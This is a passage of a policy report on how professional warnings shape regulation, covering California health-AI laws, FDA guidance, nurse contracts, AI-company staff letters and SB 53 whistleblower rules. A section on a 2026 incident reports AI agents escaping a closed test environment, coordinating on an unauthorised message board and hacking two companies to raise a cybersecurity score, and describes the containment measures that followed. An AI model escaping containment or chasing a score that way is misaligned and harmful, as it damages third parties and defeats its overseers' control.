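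SB 503 may be more useful to clinicians. According to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, developers will have to give hospitals documents describing the kinds of data they trained the software on, how they tested it and any known risks of bias. The law firm adds that developers have generally been unwilling to provide this information. Michigan's researchers had to find Epic's weaknesses themselves. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

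The vetoed AB 2575 would have banned employers from punishing staff "based solely" on their decision to override AI software or to rely on it, according to the Medical Board of California. If a program wrongly scores a patient as low-risk, a nurse accepts the score, and the patient dies, the hospital could argue in a lawsuit that the nurse's failure to override the score was the real cause of death. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that the bill would also have barred this defence. California law already stops developers and hospitals from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself, but without AB 2575 they can still try to blame the nurse.

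Some doctors disagreed with the nurses. In a letter published by the California Hospital Association, a coalition that included physicians' groups objected that AB 2575 would give staff "unrestrained authority" to override software without supervision, which could harm patients. The California Medical Association also opposed an earlier version of AB 1979, according to a California State Assembly analysis, although it had sponsored the law against automated denials two years before. Its positions probably differed because the 2024 law restrained insurers, whereas the 2026 bills also placed duties on doctors' offices.

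The coalition had a point, because the software is sometimes right when the nurse is wrong. But the word "solely" would still have allowed some discipline on other grounds, such as carelessness. Newsom gave a different reason for the veto, saying that the bill would make the Labor Commissioner, who handles retaliation complaints, decide questions of clinical standards that the office was not equipped to judge. His veto message did not mention the clause on lawsuits. A later bill could meet his objection by sending such disputes to a panel of clinicians. He objected that SB 903's restrictions were too broad, particularly the requirement that a professional approve routine screening results.

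The unions' political power explains Newsom's signatures at least as well as clinical evidence does. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that union leaders had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support for his expected presidential campaign. He had vetoed several union-backed AI bills the year before, but this time he signed seven of the nine. Both of the bills he vetoed were meant to protect health workers. The nurses' association clearly influenced AB 1979, since it sponsored the bill and opponents fought the bill for months. It got the general principle it wanted, but not the protection that would have made that principle easier to use.

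Nurses did gain some protection from a law that covers all workers. Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, lists SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", among the bills signed. It forbids employers to discipline or dismiss someone based on an automated system alone. Where an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser, told Johnson that she had struggled with the empathy software because she has a hoarse voice. Under SB 947, Kaiser could not dismiss her based on the software's score alone, though a manager could still agree with the score.

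### What the FDA tightened and loosened

State laws mostly govern who may use medical software and how. The FDA is mainly responsible for judging whether the software works, and clinicians' influence on its rules is harder to find. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, provided that, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA interpreted this exemption narrowly in its September 2022 guidance. Under that interpretation, programs that warn of sepsis or predict a particular patient's risk of a specific condition would generally count as devices and need FDA review.

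The FDA loosened that guidance in January 2026. It said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against some programs that offer only one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the clinician can check the reasoning. Software for urgent decisions is generally still regulated as a device, because a doctor who must act within minutes has too little time to check its reasoning.

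The 2022 guidance came fifteen months after the Michigan study and used sepsis as an example, but the FDA had been drafting it for years, so little of it can be attributed to the study. The later change is closer to what software developers wanted. In 2023, a coalition of developers had petitioned the FDA to withdraw the stricter 2022 version. Guidance is also non-binding, which makes it easier for the agency to reverse.

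### Bargaining with hospitals

Nurses who fail to persuade a governor can still negotiate with their employer, as about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh did in the autumn of 2026. Their union set a deadline of 15 October for a new contract (Joesbury, 2026, *Union sets Oct. 15 deadline for AGH contract talks agreement*). When the deadline passed, 99% of those voting authorised a strike if necessary (WPXI, 2026, *Allegheny General Hospital nurses vote to hold informational picket*). On 26 October they ratified a three-year agreement that raised pay and, in the nurses' words, "invests heavily in staffing and retention" (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*).

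The agreement also sets limits on AI. These were not the first in the country, although the headline of the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) called them a first. About 10,500 nurses at two New York hospital systems had ratified contracts with AI protections that February after a strike, according to Fortune (2026).

American union contracts usually let a nurse or her union file a grievance when the hospital breaks a term. Managers respond, and if the two sides can't settle it, an independent arbitrator decides. How well this works depends on the contract's wording. An arbitrator can easily tell whether a hospital gave notice before it introduced a program, or punished a nurse for overriding one where the contract forbids it, but would find it much harder to enforce a promise to use AI responsibly. A contract can provide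 the kind of protection that Newsom vetoed, and his objection about the Labor Commissioner would not apply in quite the same way to an arbitrator chosen by both sides. But a contract covers one employer, and the Pittsburgh nurses will have to bargain again in three years.

Contract terms on AI don't necessarily save jobs. In July, five months after the New York settlement, Montefiore laid off nurses in the Bronx. Some had worked in the department that checks whether insurance will cover patients' care, and they blamed AI, according to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them*. Their suspicion is plausible, since reviewing records is the kind of work AI now does well, but their account alone doesn't establish why the hospital cut their jobs.

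Professional bodies without bargaining power have mostly issued advice. The American Nurses Association convened experts in April 2026 and called for nurse-led safeguards, but hospitals do not have to adopt them.

### What a trial can settle

Some medical AI helps patients, and the best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest score. The researchers followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, because these include tumours that the screening missed.

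In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference could have been due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse, and it did. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do, according to interim results reported by ecancer.

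At least one radiologist read every scan in this trial, so the result supports the clinicians who want a person to make the decision. It also weakens any general claim that AI makes care worse, though it may not apply to other products. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a different sepsis alert from Epic's, called TREWS, at five American hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before treatment, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower for those whose doctor or nurse confirmed the alert within three hours. The hospitals did not assign patients at random, and a quick response may partly reflect a better-staffed ward. Still, the failings of Epic's early model do not prove that no sepsis alert can work.

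Trials could settle several complaints that nurses now make from experience. A hospital group could introduce staffing software on randomly chosen wards and compare falls, infections and deaths with those on other wards. Kaiser could test in the same way whether pressure to shorten calls leads nurses to miss emergencies. The results would apply to one version of a program in one kind of hospital, so a major update might require another trial.

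Trials can't settle whether a hospital should be able to blame a nurse for trusting software it told her to use, or whether a patient who is refused treatment deserves a doctor's explanation. The Swedish result also doesn't show how the time saved will be used. A screening service could use a 44% cut in reading to shorten waiting lists or to employ fewer radiologists. Wells and Park are right that technical benchmarks leave out such questions of power. But if the software finds cancers that two radiologists would have missed, a union that opposes it for other reasons should still explain its position on those cancers to patients.

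## What have AI company employees achieved by warning about their own work?

Engineers and researchers at AI companies have won promises from their employers and some legal protection for people who speak up, but have found it much harder to get binding limits on the technology. They warn about systems they build themselves, whereas nurses who object to a sepsis alert are usually criticising another company's product. AI company employees also often see test results and failures long before any regulator does.

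AI company employees differ from other frontline professionals in two ways. Many own shares in their company, so they profit from the product. A researcher who calls an AI model dangerously powerful may be helping to advertise it, whereas a pilot gains nothing by saying the same about an autopilot. Much of what AI employees fear has also not happened, so they mostly have to argue from tests and reasoning, like David Parnas, who resigned over a missile defence that nobody had built.

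### Google's military contracts

In April 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) includes an extract in which the employees demand that Google cancel the project, and publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors will ever build "warfare technology".

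*Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that a dozen employees resigned and more than 1,000 academics signed a second petition. In June a Google executive reportedly told staff that the company would not seek to extend the contract. A week later Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

This is a strong case of influence because the protest came first, Google granted most of what the protesters asked for, and the company had no other obvious reason to give up a lucrative contract. But Google worked on Maven until the contract expired, and the Pentagon found other suppliers. Both concessions were also voluntary, and in February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its website.

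In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a protest letter after news of the likely deal leaked, a number that later grew to about 1,000, but Google went ahead anyway, Nolan reports (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). The agreement says the military "should not" use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon.

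Staff had less power than in 2018. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told the reporter that layoffs had weakened employees and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists after the first protest, making it harder to organise. Refusing the Pentagon's terms had also become riskier for Google, because several competitors had accepted similar ones and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for rejecting them.

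Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees also signed a joint letter urging their companies to resist the Pentagon's pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI signed a contract. After staff dissent, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The staff probably influenced this decision, but the boycott makes it hard to say how much.

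### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in shares. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, or they would lose the shares they had already earned, as two members of Congress noted in a letter to Altman (Warren and Trahan, 2024). The agreement also forbade employees to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him millions of dollars.

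After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about them and was embarrassed. OpenAI told current and former employees that it would not enforce them. Leaked documents then appeared to show Altman's signature on papers that authorised the terms.

On 4 June, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and six withheld their names. The group argued that the public depended on insiders because companies had only weak obligations to tell governments about the risks of their systems. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much because it mainly covers reports of illegal conduct, and many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

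The "Right to Warn" letter asked AI companies to make four commitments, including an end to agreements that punish criticism. OpenAI had already dropped its exit terms because of Kokotajlo's refusal to sign them and the press coverage. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had also announced a new safety committee a week before the letter. The letter therefore came too late to have caused either change, and any influence it had is more likely to have been on the law.

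### What California's law protects

California was already considering state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required safety measures before training, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts to advise him. In June 2025 they recommended considering protection for staff who report dangerous conduct that doesn't break the law.

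Wiener's next bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. That month, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two companies publicly known to have passed that threshold, OpenAI and xAI.

The strongest protection is for "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" even if the company has broken no law. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction,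 carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

Other employees are protected only when they report a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. For example, they could report that their company had hidden an incident or made misleading claims about its safety plans.

A covered employee can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The Act doesn't protect people who go to the press, which was an important part of the 2024 letter:

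| What the letter asked of companies | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| No agreements against criticising the company over risks, and no loss of earned shares as punishment | No contract may stop covered employees from reporting to the listed people, and companies may not retaliate |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and update directors every quarter |
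| Freedom to raise concerns with the public, while protecting trade secrets | No equivalent |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information after other channels fail | No equivalent |

An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This burden of proof could help employees more than the state's fine for retaliation, which the Institute for Law & AI puts at no more than $10,000. A large developer that breaks the Act's other rules can be fined up to $1 million. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, considers even that maximum weak, Fortune (2025) reported.

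Changes made shortly before the bill passed removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Contractors often test models for dangerous behaviour, so the bill no longer protected some of the people best placed to notice it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors had tried to protect the public without exposing companies to unfair complaints or the loss of trade secrets.

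SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk in advance, so the newspaper's comparison table overstates the law's limits when it says that people who speak up before harm occurs aren't protected. But a researcher who expects a model to kill 20 people has no clear protection unless the company is also breaking a law. Even a researcher who fears a much larger disaster may hesitate to report it, because nobody can calculate how many people an unprecedented accident would kill.

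The 2024 letter probably influenced the Act's content. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the sponsors argued, as the letter had, that dangerous conduct at AI companies might not be illegal. However, Wiener had introduced SB 1047 before the letter appeared, so California would probably have considered protecting whistleblowers anyway.

### Reporting incidents in California and Europe

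SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in 2027. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the office has no clear power to make a company change anything. The FDA, by contrast, could order the Therac-25's manufacturer to produce a plan for fixing the machine.

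European rules cover more people. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It can also protect people who go public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. The AI Act applies these protections to people who report breaches of the Act, and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. But the directive covers breaches of EU law, so it may not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule, whereas SB 53 lets at least some employees report such a danger.

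The "right to warn" letter can't have caused the rules in the EU's AI Act, because EU governments gave the Act their final approval two weeks before the letter appeared.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, examined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's report, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

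It isn't clear that SB 53 would require a company to report such an event. If nobody is hurt and the damage stays below $1 billion, a break-in counts as a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it and have materially increased catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this definition covers agents that broke out of a hacking test.

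Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training. In August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI described its new requirements in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

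The incidents are the best explanation for these changes. The September pause resulted directly from a model getting online, and the new rules on internet access and containment address the failures that had just occurred. METR published its findings in August, after the first pause but before the new requirements. The findings may have influenced those requirements, and they gave outsiders an account that didn't come only from OpenAI.

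Employees' public letters seem to have mattered less here, since none had asked for these particular measures. But staff also warn their employers through ordinary safety tests. In September OpenAI shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Boeing engineers who questioned MCAS never got a result like that. Still, OpenAI made the decision itself and could relax its standards later.

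### Pacing the Frontier

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to back international work on the technology and oversight systems to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

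The published list had 1,171 signatories, and by 2 August Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, whereas the Google letter of 2018 was a protest against management. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company, and the blogger thezvi quotes the endorsement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

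The statement calls for the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but not for an immediate slowdown. This made it easier for executives to sign but left the hardest questions open, such as who would decide to slow down and how anyone would check.

Company leaders have since proposed some answers. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed laws that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

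Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within days that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Their disagreement suggests that the companies are still far from being able to pace AI progress.

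### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the differences:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
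- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Members of both parties separately introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

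Some evidence suggests that employees influenced these proposals. Trahan had taken up the complaints of OpenAI's staff in 2024, and the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth resemble what the July signatories wanted. But the break-in happened before the statement, and legislators might have responded to the break-in anyway. Amodei's plan also shares several measures with the SAFE AI Act. When the head of a company and its researchers ask for similar laws, it is hard to tell an expert warning from corporate lobbying.

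### Regulatory capture and uncertain forecasts

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that serve their own interests, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a leading company can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than a new competitor can, and a slowdown could preserve its lead. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it told legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it and many of its competitors already followed.

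SB 53 is poor evidence of capture, though. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and business groups complained that its rules for smaller ones were too light. Much of the industry also lobbied for weaker rules. The San Francisco Public Press reports that Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz put millions of dollars into a political group that tried to weaken a similar law in New York.

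Other critics think the danger is too speculative to regulate. The business groups that objected to SB 53 argued that researchers may disagree about which activities are risky, so a law should protect people only when they report illegal conduct. That would give companies a clear standard, but it would leave employees unprotected in the situations the 2024 letter described, where the law doesn't yet cover the technology's risks.

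Forecasts of AI progress are uncertain. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the July statement, wrote that she had been surprised "again and again" by how fast the technology advanced, however often she updated her predictions. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI's abilities, called the recent pace a shock. Their surprise doesn't show that faster AI will be dangerous, and the people who chose to sign may not represent most of their colleagues. But if even specialists can't predict the pace, governments that wait until they need a way to slow AI development may not have time to create one. This is a good reason to prepare the tools, though a much weaker reason to use them now.

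The break-in gave employees better evidence than they had in 2024, when they warned about losing control of autonomous systems. It showed that agents could escape a closed test and attack other companies without anyone telling them to. But it doesn't establish how likely human extinction is, the worst outcome in their letter.

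## What explains which warnings change policy?

A warning clearly needs more than accuracy to change policy. Boeing's engineers asked the right questions about MCAS but changed nothing. Hospital physicists got hardware interlocks on the Therac-25. AI company employees have obtained whistleblower protection in California but no limit on how fast their employers develop AI. Political scientists and sociologists have offered at least four explanations of why governments and organisations act on some dangers and neglect others.

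### Four explanations

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, studies focusing events, which draw attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, sets out his definition. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, causes or threatens harm to a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated debate, and that they could spur interest groups to organise. If he is right, people who give a warning will get little attention until a disaster occurs, and much more afterwards.

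Attention to a problem doesn't guarantee a change in policy, however. DeLeo and colleagues contrast the Exxon Valdez oil spill with American school shootings. The spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, while school shootings dominate debate but seldom change policy because the issue is bitterly contested. They also cite research suggesting that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for change, and that experience usually has to accumulate first. The 737 MAX fits this pattern, since the FAA grounded it only after the second crash.

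John Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, treated attention as one part of a larger process. He built on an older theory that described organisations partly as "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", a phrase quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). In his account, problems, proposed solutions and politics develop in three separate "streams". A new policy becomes possible during a brief window when people are paying attention, a workable solution exists, and officials have the motive and the power to adopt it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves on before anyone can design a solution from scratch, and that most windows close without a new policy. Professionals should therefore be more likely to change policy if they have a remedy ready when they raise a complaint. Medical physicists had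 begun preparing six years before the first known Therac-25 overdose. According to Leveson and Turner, their American association set up a group on computers in radiation therapy in 1979, and the accidents intensified its work.

Peter Haas, another political scientist, focused more on the experts. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of specialists who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, argued that officials turn to specialists when a technical issue is complex and uncertain, and that the specialists' advice can then shape how governments see the problem and their own interests. This suggests that a united profession will have more influence than a divided one. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objected that most research on the idea was limited to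 single case studies of groups of scientists. A study of one community that succeeded can't show how often equally united communities failed.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, although engineers knew that hot gas had damaged booster rocket seals on earlier shuttle flights. Each time a shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers came to accept a little more damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It implies that insiders become less likely to treat a fault as a warning the longer it continues without a disaster, so change usually requires an accident or an outsider.

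### The cases side by side

| Warning | Evidence offered | Visible victims | Body with power to act | Unity of the profession | Remedy proposed | Cost to industry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, Kennestone (1985) | One injury, no printout | One patient | FDA, apparently unaware | One physicist | None yet | Not yet at issue | No change |
| Therac-25, Tyler and after (1986–87) | Overdose reproduced on demand | Several patients | FDA | Users largely agreed | Independent interlocks | Repairs to eleven machines | Binding order |
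| Third crew member (1981) | Workload arguments, mixed accident data | None clearly linked | FAA | Divided | Clear | An extra salary per flight | Non-binding advice |
| One pilot in cruise (2025) | Simulator tests and a survey | None | EASA | Pilots' organisations united | Keep two pilots | Lost savings | Existing binding rule kept |
| MCAS before the crashes (2012–16) | Slow simulator result, design queries | None | FAA, not told | Engineers disagreed | Vague | Redesign and training | No change |
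| MCAS after the crashes (2018–20) | Two crashes | 346 dead | FAA and Congress | Union leaders critical of Boeing | Realistic assumptions about pilots, disclosure | High | Binding law |
| Antipersonnel mines (1997) | Hospital records | Thousands | None; states had to consent | Surgeons agreed, officers split | Total ban | Fell mainly on armies | Binding treaty |
| Leaving the mine ban (2025) | Threat from Russia, little data on mines | Ukrainians under attack | Each government | Defence ministries agreed | Withdrawal | Little | Five states left a binding ban |
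| Missile-defence software (1985) | Reasoning about testing | None | Congress and Pentagon | Divided | Give up the original goal | Large contracts | Official study, no limit |
| Patriot's automatic mode (1992–2003) | Research, then two shootdowns | Three aircrew | Army and Air Force | Few early critics | Training and human checks | Little | Binding limits on firing |
| Autonomous weapons (since 2009) | Mostly reasoning about future weapons | Few | None; states must consent | Mixed | Partial ban | Possibly high | Non-binding principles, talks continuing |
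| Sentencing scores, Wisconsin (2016) | Unequal error rates | Few identifiable | State Supreme Court | Divided | Disputed | Small | Mandatory cautions, no ban |
| Insurers' automated refusals, California (2024) | Mass refusals by one insurer | Patients denied payment | Legislature | Doctors' association united | A clinician decides | Moderate | Binding law |
| AI company staff (2024–26) | Tests and reasoning, later a break-in | Hacked companies | Legislatures; weak regulators | Unclear | Clear on whistleblowing, vague on pace | Potentially very high | Binding whistleblower law, no limit on pace |

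Many of these entries are judgements, and fourteen well-known cases are too few for statistics, but one pattern stands out. New binding rules that restricted the technology itself usually came when someone could point to people it had harmed. Critics of sentencing scores and staff at AI companies had no clear victims to point to. The critics got written cautions and the staff got whistleblower protection, but courts could keep using the scores and companies could keep building more powerful models. States did, however, ban blinding lasers before there were clear victims.

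The kind of harm may also affect whether a warning changes policy. Kingdon found that crises influenced transport policy more than health policy, according to Mowl's notes on MIT's course website. An airliner crash kills many people at once, in public, whereas the Therac-25 injured six patients one at a time, at four hospitals, over about nineteen months.

A clear remedy seems to help but does not guarantee a change in policy. The pilots' union, ALPA, made a simple request for a third seat and did not get it. Cost to industry is also a poor predictor of which warnings change policy. Congress imposed expensive reforms on Boeing, while a ban on sentencing scores was not adopted even though it would have cost industry little.

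### Testing the explanations in pairs

The physicists at Kennestone and Tyler both used the Therac-25 and dealt with the same company and regulator, but only the Tyler physicist got action. The FDA declared the machine defective three weeks after the second Tyler overdose. Kingdon's theory doesn't explain this well, because the FDA acted before anyone had a proper solution and didn't insist on a turntable interlock until nine months later. Haas's theory doesn't help either, because the physicists formed their user group after the FDA had acted.

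The more obvious difference is that Fritz Hager, at Tyler, could produce an overdose on demand. But the FDA had also heard about Tyler promptly, so we can't tell from these two cases whether the demonstration or the informed regulator mattered. The accident at Hamilton, Ontario, helps because officials there were involved but nobody had been able to reproduce the fault. Canadian officials had legal power over the manufacturer, AECL, and asked for an interlock, but did not get one before the next patients died. This suggests that Hager's demonstration made a difference, although reproducible evidence isn't central to any of the four theories.

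Pilots warned about smaller crews in both 1981 and 2025, but prevailed only in 2025. Focusing events can't explain the difference, because neither decision followed a disaster. McLucas and colleagues noted that the main US airlines completed more than four million passenger flights in 1980 without a fatal accident.

Haas's theory does better, but the most influential experts were specialists chosen by officials, not the pilots. In 1981 the Task Force relied on specialists from NASA and the Air Force whom it described as having "no ax to grind", and in 2025 EASA relied on researchers it had commissioned. Officials followed these specialists both times, and the pilots succeeded only when the specialists agreed with them. Both decisions also left existing practice unchanged. In practice, the burden of proof fell on the union in 1981 and on the manufacturers in 2025, and the four theories do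 little to explain who bears it.

Governments banned landmines in 1997, and five of them have now left the treaty, although the surgeons' evidence is as good as it ever was. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but it drew attention to a danger that made some governments want mines back. A focusing event can therefore weaken a safety rule as well as produce one. The surgeons had not changed their minds, but ministers were now listening to military planners, and Haas's theory gives no way to predict which experts a government will consult.

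Kingdon's theory fits the withdrawals because people were paying attention, the treaty already allowed members to leave, and the governments were willing. But all three elements are easy to find after any decision. A proper test would require identifying an open window beforehand and predicting what would happen. The pair is also imperfect because the countries that left were not typical members; Finland, for example, had joined late.

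The theories can be combined. In *Who Is a Stream?*, Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) argue that expert communities define problems, while other groups design solutions and win political support. This fits the landmine campaign well, since the surgeons defined the problem and the campaigners and Canada designed the solution and won support for it.

Vaughan's theory explains why people inside organisations stay silent better than it explains why rules change. It fits the Therac-25 operator who had stopped noticing malfunction messages, and the US Army, which for years tolerated Patriot's trouble in telling friend from foe. It fits Boeing less well, because the engineers' mistake there was trusting an untested assumption about pilots. They had not become used to a fault that kept recurring harmlessly, since the MAX was not yet in service when they asked their questions.

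### Alarms that proved false

Any comparison of this kind favours warnings that came true, because those are the ones people remember. Suppose engineers question 1,000 features of a new aircraft, and ten of those features later contribute to crashes. An investigator who starts from the crashes will find only the ten correct warnings, while a manager who read every query beforehand would also have seen the 990 that came to nothing. The manager might still be wrong to ignore them, because even a 1% chance of a crash can justify an afternoon of simulator testing.

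The European Environment Agency's first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, contains 14 case studies of hazards such as asbestos. In the concluding chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, the editors explain that they asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came and what the authorities did about it. The selection is biased because it includes only cases in which nobody took preventive action despite a warning. Regulators can learn a lot from it about how warnings get lost, but not how often warnings are right.

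The second volume, in 2013, tried to correct this with the review of 88 alleged false alarms that accepted only four as genuine. For a case to count, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, required at least 67% confidence in the later scientific evidence that the regulated activity did not pose the suspected risk. They sorted the 88 cases as follows:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
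|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

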